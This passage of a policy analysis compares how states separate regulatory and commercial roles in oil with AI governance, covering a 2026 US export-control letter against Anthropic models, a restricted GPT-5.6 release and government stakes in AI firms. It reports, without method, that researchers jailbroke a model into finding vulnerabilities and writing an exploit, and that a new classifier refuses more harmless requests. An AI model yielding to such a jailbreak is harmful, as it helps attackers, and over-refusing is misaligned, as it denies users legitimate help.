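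The regulator could hardly have prevented this, because it awards exploration blocks and oversees the companies' work in them, but the corruption was in Petrobras's purchasing. Separation stops a company from supervising itself as an oil producer, but doesn't determine who supervises its purchases of refineries and ships. As with Statoil at Mongstad, that job fell to the board and the politicians who appointed it, and in Brazil some of those politicians were taking the money. Heller and colleagues still listed Petrobras as satisfactory on public accountability in July 2014, because they relied on an index that mainly measured what companies disclosed.

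**Mexico** took regulatory powers from its state company, Pemex, under a 2013 constitutional reform that also let private companies back into the industry. Heller and colleagues had rated Pemex low before the reform because it could not stop its output from falling or attract enough investment. The National Hydrocarbons Commission, created in 2008, became autonomous and ran the auctions for new contracts. A government that opposed the reform took office in December 2018 and halted the auctions. Its successor had the constitution amended in December 2024, and in March 2025 new laws abolished the commission and moved its work to the energy ministry.

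Mexico reversed course because the governing party objected to the commission's purpose and had the votes to change the constitution, not because the country lacked experts. The party presented the change as a way to simplify government and save money, much as the American Interior Department did when it merged its offshore bureaus. Separate regulators depend on a political majority willing to leave them alone, and strong political competition makes it more likely that a party hostile to them will eventually win a majority.

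### Does capacity have to come first?

Hickey and Mohan advise that it often makes sense to delay separation where organisations are weak and the elite is divided. Thurber and colleagues reached a similar view about weak states. The case for waiting is that one competent body can do more than three incompetent ones, and that a government can hardly hold a body to account for work that the body cannot do.

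A body that holds all the roles may become strong enough to block their separation. Algeria tried to separate them in 2005, when its national oil company, Sonatrach, was highly skilled and the rest of the state was not. Sonatrach had the political power to fight back, and the new regulators struggled to get started, although roles did become clearer. Nigeria's national oil company, NNPC, had little technical skill but resisted separation through patronage. Brazil avoided this problem because its other institutions had grown along with its oil company, Petrobras. Countries therefore need to build capacity first in the bodies that will check the company, because building up the company alone may make later reform harder.

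Waiting for a regulator to be ready also does harm, as Angola's accounts show, and some skills come only from doing the work. Ghana's new regulator was weak for its first two or three years and then became partly effective, which could not have happened if the government had waited until it was ready.

As a partial solution, Heller and Marcel suggest that a weak state create a technical agency to award licences and monitor companies, keep policy in the ministry, and do without a national oil company. The state then needs experts in two bodies instead of three, and no part of it has a drilling business to protect. Norwegian advisers often recommended this, including in Timor-Leste and São Tomé, though both governments wanted a company. Among low-capacity countries, Heller and Marcel recommend full separation only for those with large proven reserves and lasting foreign help.

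### What the comparisons measured

These studies are a weak basis for firm rules. They cover ten, fifteen and five cases, and none drew its countries at random. *Should oil-producing countries emulate the "Norwegian Model"?*, from Stanford's energy research programme (PESD), explains that the Stanford group chose from countries it was already examining for a larger project on national oil companies. Heller and Marcel picked theirs to cover each type of arrangement, and they call their findings preliminary hypotheses. Heller worked on both the 2011 and the 2012 studies, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between studies by different people. The OECD paper is more independent, and it reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

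Governments also choose their own arrangements, and a state that can already run three bodies is more likely to create them. Its success then counts as evidence for separation, even if its existing capacity was the cause. Geology matters more than any of these factors, as Heller and Marcel acknowledge. Brazil's deep-water fields would have improved the measured performance of almost any arrangement that allowed Petrobras to drill them.

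The largest gap in these studies is safety. According to Hickey and Mohan, *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* judged an oil sector mainly by how reliably it produced revenue for the government. Heller and Marcel's eight criteria include revenue, efficient production and audits, but not accidents, spills or workers' deaths. Hickey and Mohan asked whether regulators could monitor foreign companies and check the costs those companies claimed back from production, but they did not rate safety separately either.

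The evidence for combining the roles concerns oil production and revenue collection, which a body that wants production has every reason to do well. By these measures, the American Minerals Management Service could have seemed successful until the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

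## Which roles governments now hold in AI

Governments have policy, regulatory and commercial roles in AI. Their policy role is much the same as in oil, but they hold the other two in smaller pieces.

The regulatory role has two parts, evaluation and enforcement. An evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software and writing the code to exploit it. An enforcer can fine a model's developer or make it withdraw the model. In oil, an inspector who finds a faulty valve can usually also stop production. Most AI evaluators can only report what they find, and many need the developer's consent to test.

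In its commercial role, a government may fund AI through grants and subsidies, own shares in companies, run supercomputers on which others train models, or buy AI for its own offices and armed forces. Each of these gives the state a different reason to go easy on developers. A funder wants its grants to look well spent, and an owner wants its shares to rise. A buyer wants the best model quickly, though it also suffers if the model is unsafe.

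The table leaves out buying AI, which almost every ministry does. The American row describes 2026, and the other rows describe arrangements that governments had set up or announced by the end of 2025.

| Government | Policy | Evaluator | Enforcer | Funder or owner | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce); National Security Agency for classified cyber tests | Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce), through export controls | Commerce (chip subsidies, shares); National Science Foundation | Department of Energy laboratories |
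| European Union | Commission, with Parliament and member states | AI Office (Commission) | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other uses | Commission research programmes; European Innovation Council Fund | EuroHPC Joint Undertaking |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI Security Institute (same department) | Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner | Sovereign AI Unit (same department); UK Research and Innovation | UK Research and Innovation |
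| China | State Council and its planning commission | Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public | Cyberspace Administration | State investment funds | State telecom companies and local governments |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Data and AI Authority | Same authority, through voluntary ethics assessments | Same authority, for personal data | Public Investment Fund, owner of the AI company Humain | Humain |
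| Norway | Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance | No dedicated body for frontier AI | Norwegian Communications Authority, as coordinator | Research Council of Norway | Sigma2, the national supercomputing company |

### Promoting and policing from the same office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It also supports European AI, partly by helping start-ups get time on public supercomputers. When the Commission created the office in 2024, it put compliance, safety and innovation in separate units, much as the American offshore regulator kept its accountants apart from its inspectors. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the power to fine developers of these models would begin. Most of the largest developers are American, so a goal conflict could make the office lenient towards European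 companies or severe towards their foreign rivals.

Britain combines more of these roles under one minister. Its technology department houses the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier AI, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British companies. It also leads the drive for public services to use AI. In February 2025 the department changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", and in the same announcement disclosed an agreement with the American developer Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so the department has a formal conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that anyone softened a test. The institute has no power to block a model, so the department's other aims could affect which risks the institute studies and what it publishes, but not an enforcement decision.

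China spreads the work among more bodies. In 2023 seven of them, led by the Cyberspace Administration, jointly issued the country's rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. The seven included the planning commission and the industry ministry, whose job is to make Chinese industry grow. In January 2025 the state set up a national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan. Different bodies handle funding and regulation, but one party leadership directs them all and settles disputes between them.

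The Saudi Data and AI Authority drafts the country's AI strategy, enforces its personal data law and builds systems for the government. It also developed an Arabic language model, ALLaM. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the authority, the Public Investment Fund and Humain, the AI company that the fund owns. If the authority objected to Humain's plans, both would take the dispute to him. Angola's oil sector worked similarly while Sonangol and the rest of the state answered to one president.

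Norway has applied part of its oil model to AI. In 2025 the government chose the Norwegian Communications Authority to coordinate supervision under the EU's AI Act, which Norway follows as a member of the European Economic Area. It gave the job of promoting AI to the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, whose new centre, KI-Norge (AI Norway), helps companies and public bodies use AI and lets them try out new systems with guidance from officials. The two agencies are separate but both answer to the minister of digitalisation, roughly as the petroleum directorate and Statoil both answered to one minister in 1972. Norway has no company developing frontier AI, so the arrangement has not come under strain.

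### The American Commerce Department

The United States has the leading AI companies, and its Commerce Department holds more of the roles than any other American body. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technologies companies need a licence to export. Another part of the department manages the subsidies that Congress approved in 2022 to bring chip factories to the United States, and the government has since exchanged some of those subsidies for shares.

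The Commerce Department also promotes American industry abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a programme for exporting American AI, so the commerce secretary is now responsible for both promoting and restricting those exports. The department's AI evaluation centre has a promotional role too. When the department renamed the centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in June 2025, it also gave it the task of guarding American companies against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

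Having the evaluator and the enforcer both in Commerce plausibly improves coordination, as Carrigan's work on combined agencies predicts. The evaluator can pass a worrying result to the enforcer without going through another department, and both can use the same technical staff. The evidence on whether Commerce achieved this comes from June and July 2026, when the government intervened in two model releases within three weeks.

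### The order of 2 June

Shortly before the first intervention, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Arguments inside the administration about how strict to be had delayed it for weeks. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

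Developers could then join a voluntary framework. A company would ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

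The order gave Commerce a minor role. It required the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, who would act through the standards institute that houses CAISI, but the May draft lacked even that requirement. The order did not list Commerce among the offices that the NSA's director must consult about which models are covered.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use that section to require licences, but this is narrower than the ban on licensing that officials and journalists have since described. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Commerce already had export controls.

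### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the American law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls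 the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

A report from Amazon prompted the letter. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was dangerous. The company gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from competitors. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

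The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities damaged the government's trust in the company. This reason is separate from the danger of the model itself, and a company cannot easily prepare for it.

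#### The legal power

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something. A commentary in Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally requires. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

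The lawyers had several doubts about whether these provisions stretched far enough:

- The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
- Users reach these models over the internet and never receive a copy. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought it lacked that power.
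- Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. A rule from January 2025 covered only model weights, the numbers that a company obtains by training a model, and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

The department's position also has some support. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' cyberattack capabilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The Lawfare commentary found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No court had ruled on the letter when an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have it struck down.

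#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It gave no exemption for Fable 5, the public version. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick believed Anthropic had put suitable safeguards in place.

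Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It now blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also offered the government early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

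### GPT-5.6

The other intervention involved no legal order. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month and expected to release it in stages. In late June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

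OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave around 20 companies access. It had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told the government which partners were taking part. It adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

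CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the model, and OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. A White House official then denied that the administration had approved it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" because companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

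The denial is right about the law, since nobody had cited a power that would have let the government stop the release. But OpenAI accepted the limits during the two weeks that Anthropic's models were offline under a Commerce letter. OpenAI had been talking to the government since before that letter and may well have agreed to something similar anyway, but it could also see what Commerce could do to a company that released first.

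### Effects of the overlap, and suspicions about it

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, confirmed to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter, and said that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not require their formal agreement.

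The lack of outside review is therefore on record, but it resulted from the kind of letter Commerce used, which the department could have used even if CAISI had been part of another department. The overlap changed where the export bureau, as enforcer, got its advice. When committee members pressed Kessler on whether the bureau had made its own analysis, he said that this job belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. An evaluator in another department would have brought at least one person from outside Commerce into the decision.

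CAISI's findings also seem to give the letter little support. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was their view of the old ones, it is hard to see how their work supported switching the model off. They may have reached that view only after 12 June, or Lutnick may have had other evidence, such as classified intelligence. Kessler's reported answers do not settle which. Asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said only that the letter had been based on the department's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

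Having the evaluator and enforcer in one department most clearly affects companies' consent to testing. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the June order's framework. He was in effect using the threat of export controls to support a voluntary scheme. This is why critiques such as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* call the scheme voluntary in name only.

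Whether evaluators should be tied to an enforcer depends on what one wants from them. British oil operators cannot run a platform until the regulator has accepted their safety case, and few people now object to that. If no enforcer can act on testers' findings, a company can release a model even after they find a serious danger. But British operators know in advance what the rules are and which body applies them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this power should come from a law with a fair and transparent process.

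Conflict between promotion and safety, the main worry about combined agencies in oil, is much harder to find in AI. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners without a licence from accessing the two newest models of a leading American company, even though the department also promotes American AI abroad. This single case does not show that promotion never wins, and security officials outside Commerce were pressing for caution at the time. The Commerce bureau that imposed the restriction had also gone since October 2025 without adding anyone to its export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008. Eagerness for trade might explain the gap, but there are other possible explanations, and S&P Global gives no cause.

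Commerce is also suspected of favouritism. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that it applied export controls selectively to a company the administration disliked. Anthropic, which was in court with the Pentagon at the time, received an order, while OpenAI received a request. But the timing also differed. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government received Amazon's report, so there was no launch to delay, whereas OpenAI had not yet released its model. Cooperation explains less of the difference in treatment, since Anthropic had also given the government its model to test in the weeks before release. The known facts fit both favouritism and an ordinary difference in timing.

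The choice of partners creates a similar risk. Around 20 companies had GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before their competitors, and the government had a say in which ones. Early access is worth money to the companies that get it and to developers who want to please them. An official choosing partners for security reasons could also use the choice to reward friends. Nobody has produced evidence of that, but without published criteria an outsider could not tell whether a company was chosen for security reasons or as a favor.

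The GPT-5.6 case also left it unclear who in government was responsible, unlike the Anthropic letter. Commerce alone decided on that letter and Lutnick signed it, so Congress at least knew whose decision it was. With GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back, CAISI ran the tests and Lutnick wanted everyone's approval, but nobody officially approved anything. Cheon's study of national oil companies found that firms can escape scrutiny where several bodies have overlapping powers. Here, the overlap made the government hard to scrutinise.

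Published rules would help with both problems. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could still share their models with other governments.

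## Owning shares in the AI companies a government regulates

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline, also looks after the American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. His department agreed in August 2025 to take almost 10 per cent of the company. By the summer of 2026 the administration was also discussing taking shares in frontier AI developers.

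A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price falls when investors expect lower profits. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model could help someone break into a power grid, and the enforcer delays its release by three months. Rivals win customers and the developer's value falls. A government that owns shares bears part of that loss. It also gains when the company takes business from its rivals and loses its whole investment if the company fails, so it has a motive to steer contracts to the company and to rescue it.

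The owner's interest doesn't always conflict with safety. A disaster traced to one model could ruin the company that made it, so a patient owner has reason to want careful testing. But delays for testing cost money now, and the disaster may never happen.

### Intel

Intel signed the agreement with the Commerce Department on 22 August (Intel filing, 2025). The government took 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in all. It needed no new money from Congress because it used grants left over from the 2022 chip subsidies (Patterson and Mallaby, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*).

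The government promised to be a passive owner. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's assurance that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. The stake has done very well as an investment, as Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) reported that April.

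In practice the government's relationship with Intel is closer than their contract suggests. According to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, telephoned Lutnick before the company announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, and Lutnick approved. The sale would dilute the government's holding. Any company might consult its largest shareholder before such a sale, so the call doesn't prove meddling. But unlike most large shareholders, the government also decides which technologies need an export licence.

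Favouritism towards Intel is better documented. Mallaby, citing The New York Times, says that Lutnick called other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to include Intel when they next needed chips. Lutnick might have made those calls even if the government owned no Intel shares, since it wants to depend less on factories in Taiwan, and outsiders cannot separate that motive from the government's financial interest in the company.

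One decision went the other way. In March 2026 the head of the US Patent and Trademark Office, which belongs to the Commerce Department, ruled that partial government ownership can stop a company from challenging a patent before the office's tribunal. The case concerned a Chinese display maker, but Bloomberg Government's *Intel's Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026) points out that Intel's opponents in patent disputes may now use the same argument. An official of the department that holds the government's Intel shares adopted a rule that could lower their value, though he may not have had Intel in mind.

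The legality of the US government's 10% stake in Intel is in dispute. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in March 2026, calling the deal an "extortionary" seizure. In April the Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026).

### OpenAI's 5 per cent and the Alaska model

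Unlike a stake in Intel, which makes chips, a stake in OpenAI would give the government part of a company whose models it tests before release. OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025, according to *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the NOTUS article that broke the story in June 2026. Companies would hand over the shares voluntarily. A source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

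On 2 July the Financial Times reported, according to CTV News, that OpenAI had proposed that it and the other leading American developers each put 5 per cent of their equity into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. That week Lutnick's department was still testing GPT-5.6. Nobody has shown a link between the proposal and the testing, and Altman had raised the idea long before the government asked for any delay. Still, OpenAI was offering a gift worth tens of billions of dollars to a department that was examining its model.

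OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration about a government investment were at a very early stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. They appear not to have led to an agreement by December. The chip subsidy law that the government used to take a stake in Intel doesn't cover AI developers, so a deal would probably need an act of Congress. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critique from a free-market think tank, lists what Congress would have to settle: the fund, the agency that receives the shares, the rules for selling them and the use of the proceeds.

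Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and lease payments from oil and other minerals. The state may not spend this principal, which a state-owned corporation invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Each year the legislature can draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five recent years, and it divides the money between the state budget and equal payments to eligible residents.

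Alaska's fund receives cash rather than shares from the oil companies that the state regulates. It spreads that cash over thousands of investments, so one company's bad year barely affects it. The reported OpenAI plan would copy Alaska's payments to citizens but fill the fund with shares in a handful of companies, all in one industry. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper suggested a fund holding diversified assets, which is closer to Alaska's practice.

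### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the state to own far more of the AI companies and to vote its shares. In June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI work so that the tax applied only to the AI part.

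A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would bar the commission from selling shares and anyone from using the fund for bailouts.

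The fund's payments would be hard to finance. Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and wants to pay out 5 per cent of it a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Since the fund couldn't sell anything, Sanders told reporters the money would come from company dividends. The holders of the other half of the shares would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit at present.

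His office also states that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund and the payments would still shrink.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it has not become law. But Trump shares part of its premise. The day after other newspapers picked up NOTUS's first report on the talks, he told reporters that government stakes would make Americans partners in the AI revolution. He said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

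### What a 90-day delay would cost the state

Suppose the government holds 5 per cent of OpenAI and a regulator delays the company's next model by 90 days, the period in the unsigned May draft of Trump's June order. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports that the company's latest funding round valued it at $852 billion, which would make the state's holding worth $42.6 billion. Assume that investors respond to the delay by cutting the company's value by 4 per cent, an invented figure; the true one could be far smaller or larger.

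The company loses $34.1 billion in value, and the state's shares lose $1.7 billion. The state would lose $0.4 billion if the company's value fell by 1 per cent, and $4.3 billion if it fell by 10 per cent.

The state already has an interest of this kind, because it taxes profits. The federal rate is 21 per cent, so for every $79 that shareholders expect to keep, the Treasury expects $21. If the company's value is the sum of its expected profits after tax, a $34.1 billion loss to shareholders means a loss of $9.1 billion in future tax ($34.1 billion × 21/79).

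This overstates the Treasury's interest, because companies can claim deductions. Fortune cites reports that OpenAI made a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025, and the company can deduct at least some past losses from later profits. But even if deductions halved the tax, the state would lose more than twice as much in tax as on its shares. On these assumptions, a 5 per cent holding adds roughly a fifth to two-fifths to the financial interest the government already has through tax.

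The two interests differ when customers can switch to a rival. If customers who can't get OpenAI's new model buy Anthropic's instead, the Treasury taxes Anthropic's profits. The table shows the state's loss if none of the $34.1 billion moves to other American developers, and if half does.

| State's interest | Loss if no value moves to rivals | Loss if half moves to American rivals |
|---|---|---|
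| 5% of OpenAI only | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 5% of every leading American developer | $1.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Corporate tax at 21%, before deductions | $9.1 billion | $4.5 billion |

A government that taxes AI companies has a reason to want the whole industry to be profitable, but if it owns shares in one company, it also has a reason to want that company to beat its competitors. OpenAI has suggested that its competitors also give the government 5 per cent stakes. This would remove much of the favouritism, though the state would still have a reason to favour those companies over start-ups in which it held no shares. American Action Forum warns that an owner with a stake in every large rival has little reason to want them to compete hard.

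The government's potential loss also grows with the companies' value. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be worth trillions. The same delay would cost a 5 per cent owner of a $3 trillion company $6 billion. Under Sanders's bill, a safety rule that lowered the value of all the companies by 4 per cent would cost the fund $280 billion.

### Who in government would feel the loss

A sum of $1.7 billion is about 0.02 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends in a year. A fall in the price of shares the Treasury doesn't mean to sell leaves that spending unchanged. A finance ministry has little reason to fight a safety rule over such a sum.

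A **minister** has more reason, because share prices are public and ministers like to claim credit for them. The White House has advertised the Intel stake as a "direct windfall for American taxpayers", according to NOTUS, and Trump joked in June that he "should be a stockbroker". A minister who has boasted of a gain has to explain a fall, whereas the press rarely covers tax that a company might have paid in 2035. If Lutnick held OpenAI's shares along with Intel's, he would have to answer for OpenAI's share price while also having the power to order its models offline.

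The regulator's own staff would gain nothing from the shares. The conflict would affect the people who test models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation only through the secretary they work for. The American offshore inspectors were in much the same position. There is little evidence that Norway's safety regulator was lenient with Equinor, but it was a separate agency, and its ministry did not hold the shares.

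So a small stake probably does little to the state's finances and rather more to the judgement of whichever politician looks after it.

### Sharing the gains, softening the rules

The case for public ownership starts from the unequal distribution of wealth. According to Mallaby, the richest 1 per cent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the poorer half own about 2.5 per cent. If AI makes capital more valuable and labour less so, people without shares will fall further behind. Sanders adds that AI companies built their products from the accumulated knowledge and creative work of millions of people, who therefore have a claim on the proceeds.

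Sanders also sees shares as a way to regulate. He told NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that the public should be able to refuse companies' harmful projects, and that Altman was "not enthusiastic" when they met. A state with half the votes could stop a dangerous release without passing a law or defending an order in court. Ownership could therefore strengthen enforcement, rather than soften it as is usually feared, but it would also combine regulatory and commercial roles in one agency. The commissioners who voted to hold back a model would also be responsible for the fund that pays every household.

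Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government with shares in AI companies might become "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, warned of a "corporate-government fusion". Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects other countries to demand similar stakes in exchange for access to their markets. Their regulators would then have conflicts of interest too.

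A company may also expect something in return for giving away a $42.6 billion stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and against their struggle to make a profit. Mallaby thinks OpenAI wants investors to see the government on its side before it sells shares to the public. If so, the stake would benefit OpenAI even if no official relaxed a rule, because investors would expect government contracts and perhaps a rescue.

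Owning shares in a company makes a government more tempted to rescue it, but governments also rescue companies they own no shares in. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government acquired about 92 per cent of the insurer AIG and 60 per cent of General Motors by rescuing them. It sold its shares within about five years, losing roughly $10 billion on General Motors. A government that depends on an AI developer for its own work, or fears a market crash, might rescue the developer without owning any shares in it.

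If the aim is to raise money, a tax achieves much the same without making the state an owner. Anthropic has proposed a "digital dividend" paid from taxes on the AI sector. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes every form of state ownership, also prefers broad taxes and general rules. The best argument for shares over tax is that a company can be worth hundreds of billions while making no taxable profit, and only a shareholder has a claim on that value. But the state can't spend that value without selling shares or receiving dividends. Sanders's bill forbids selling the shares, and companies that lose money seldom pay dividends.

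### Trying the oil remedies

#### A different ministry votes the shares

Norway handed its Equinor shares to the trade ministry, and the American equivalent would be to take the AI and Intel shares away from the Commerce Department. That would remove the most direct conflict of interest, because the secretary who signs export-control letters would no longer be accountable for the value of the shares.

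A ministry with no role in regulating the industry is harder to find for AI than it was for oil. American Action Forum names the Treasury as an alternative holder, but Trump's June order put the Treasury among the agencies that design the testing of frontier models. Whichever department holds the shares, its head and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, both answer to the president, who took a personal interest in the Intel deal. Moving the votes to another department would also change little, because the Intel contract already commits them to the company's board, and Lutnick needed no votes to recommend Intel to its customers.

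#### A passive fund holds the shares

A fund with its own managers, no board seats and a duty to earn a return would stop ministers from directing a company through the government's shares. It would also give the company's chief executive someone other than a minister to contact. But the government would give up the control that Sanders wants, because a fund that never votes against management can't block a harmful release.

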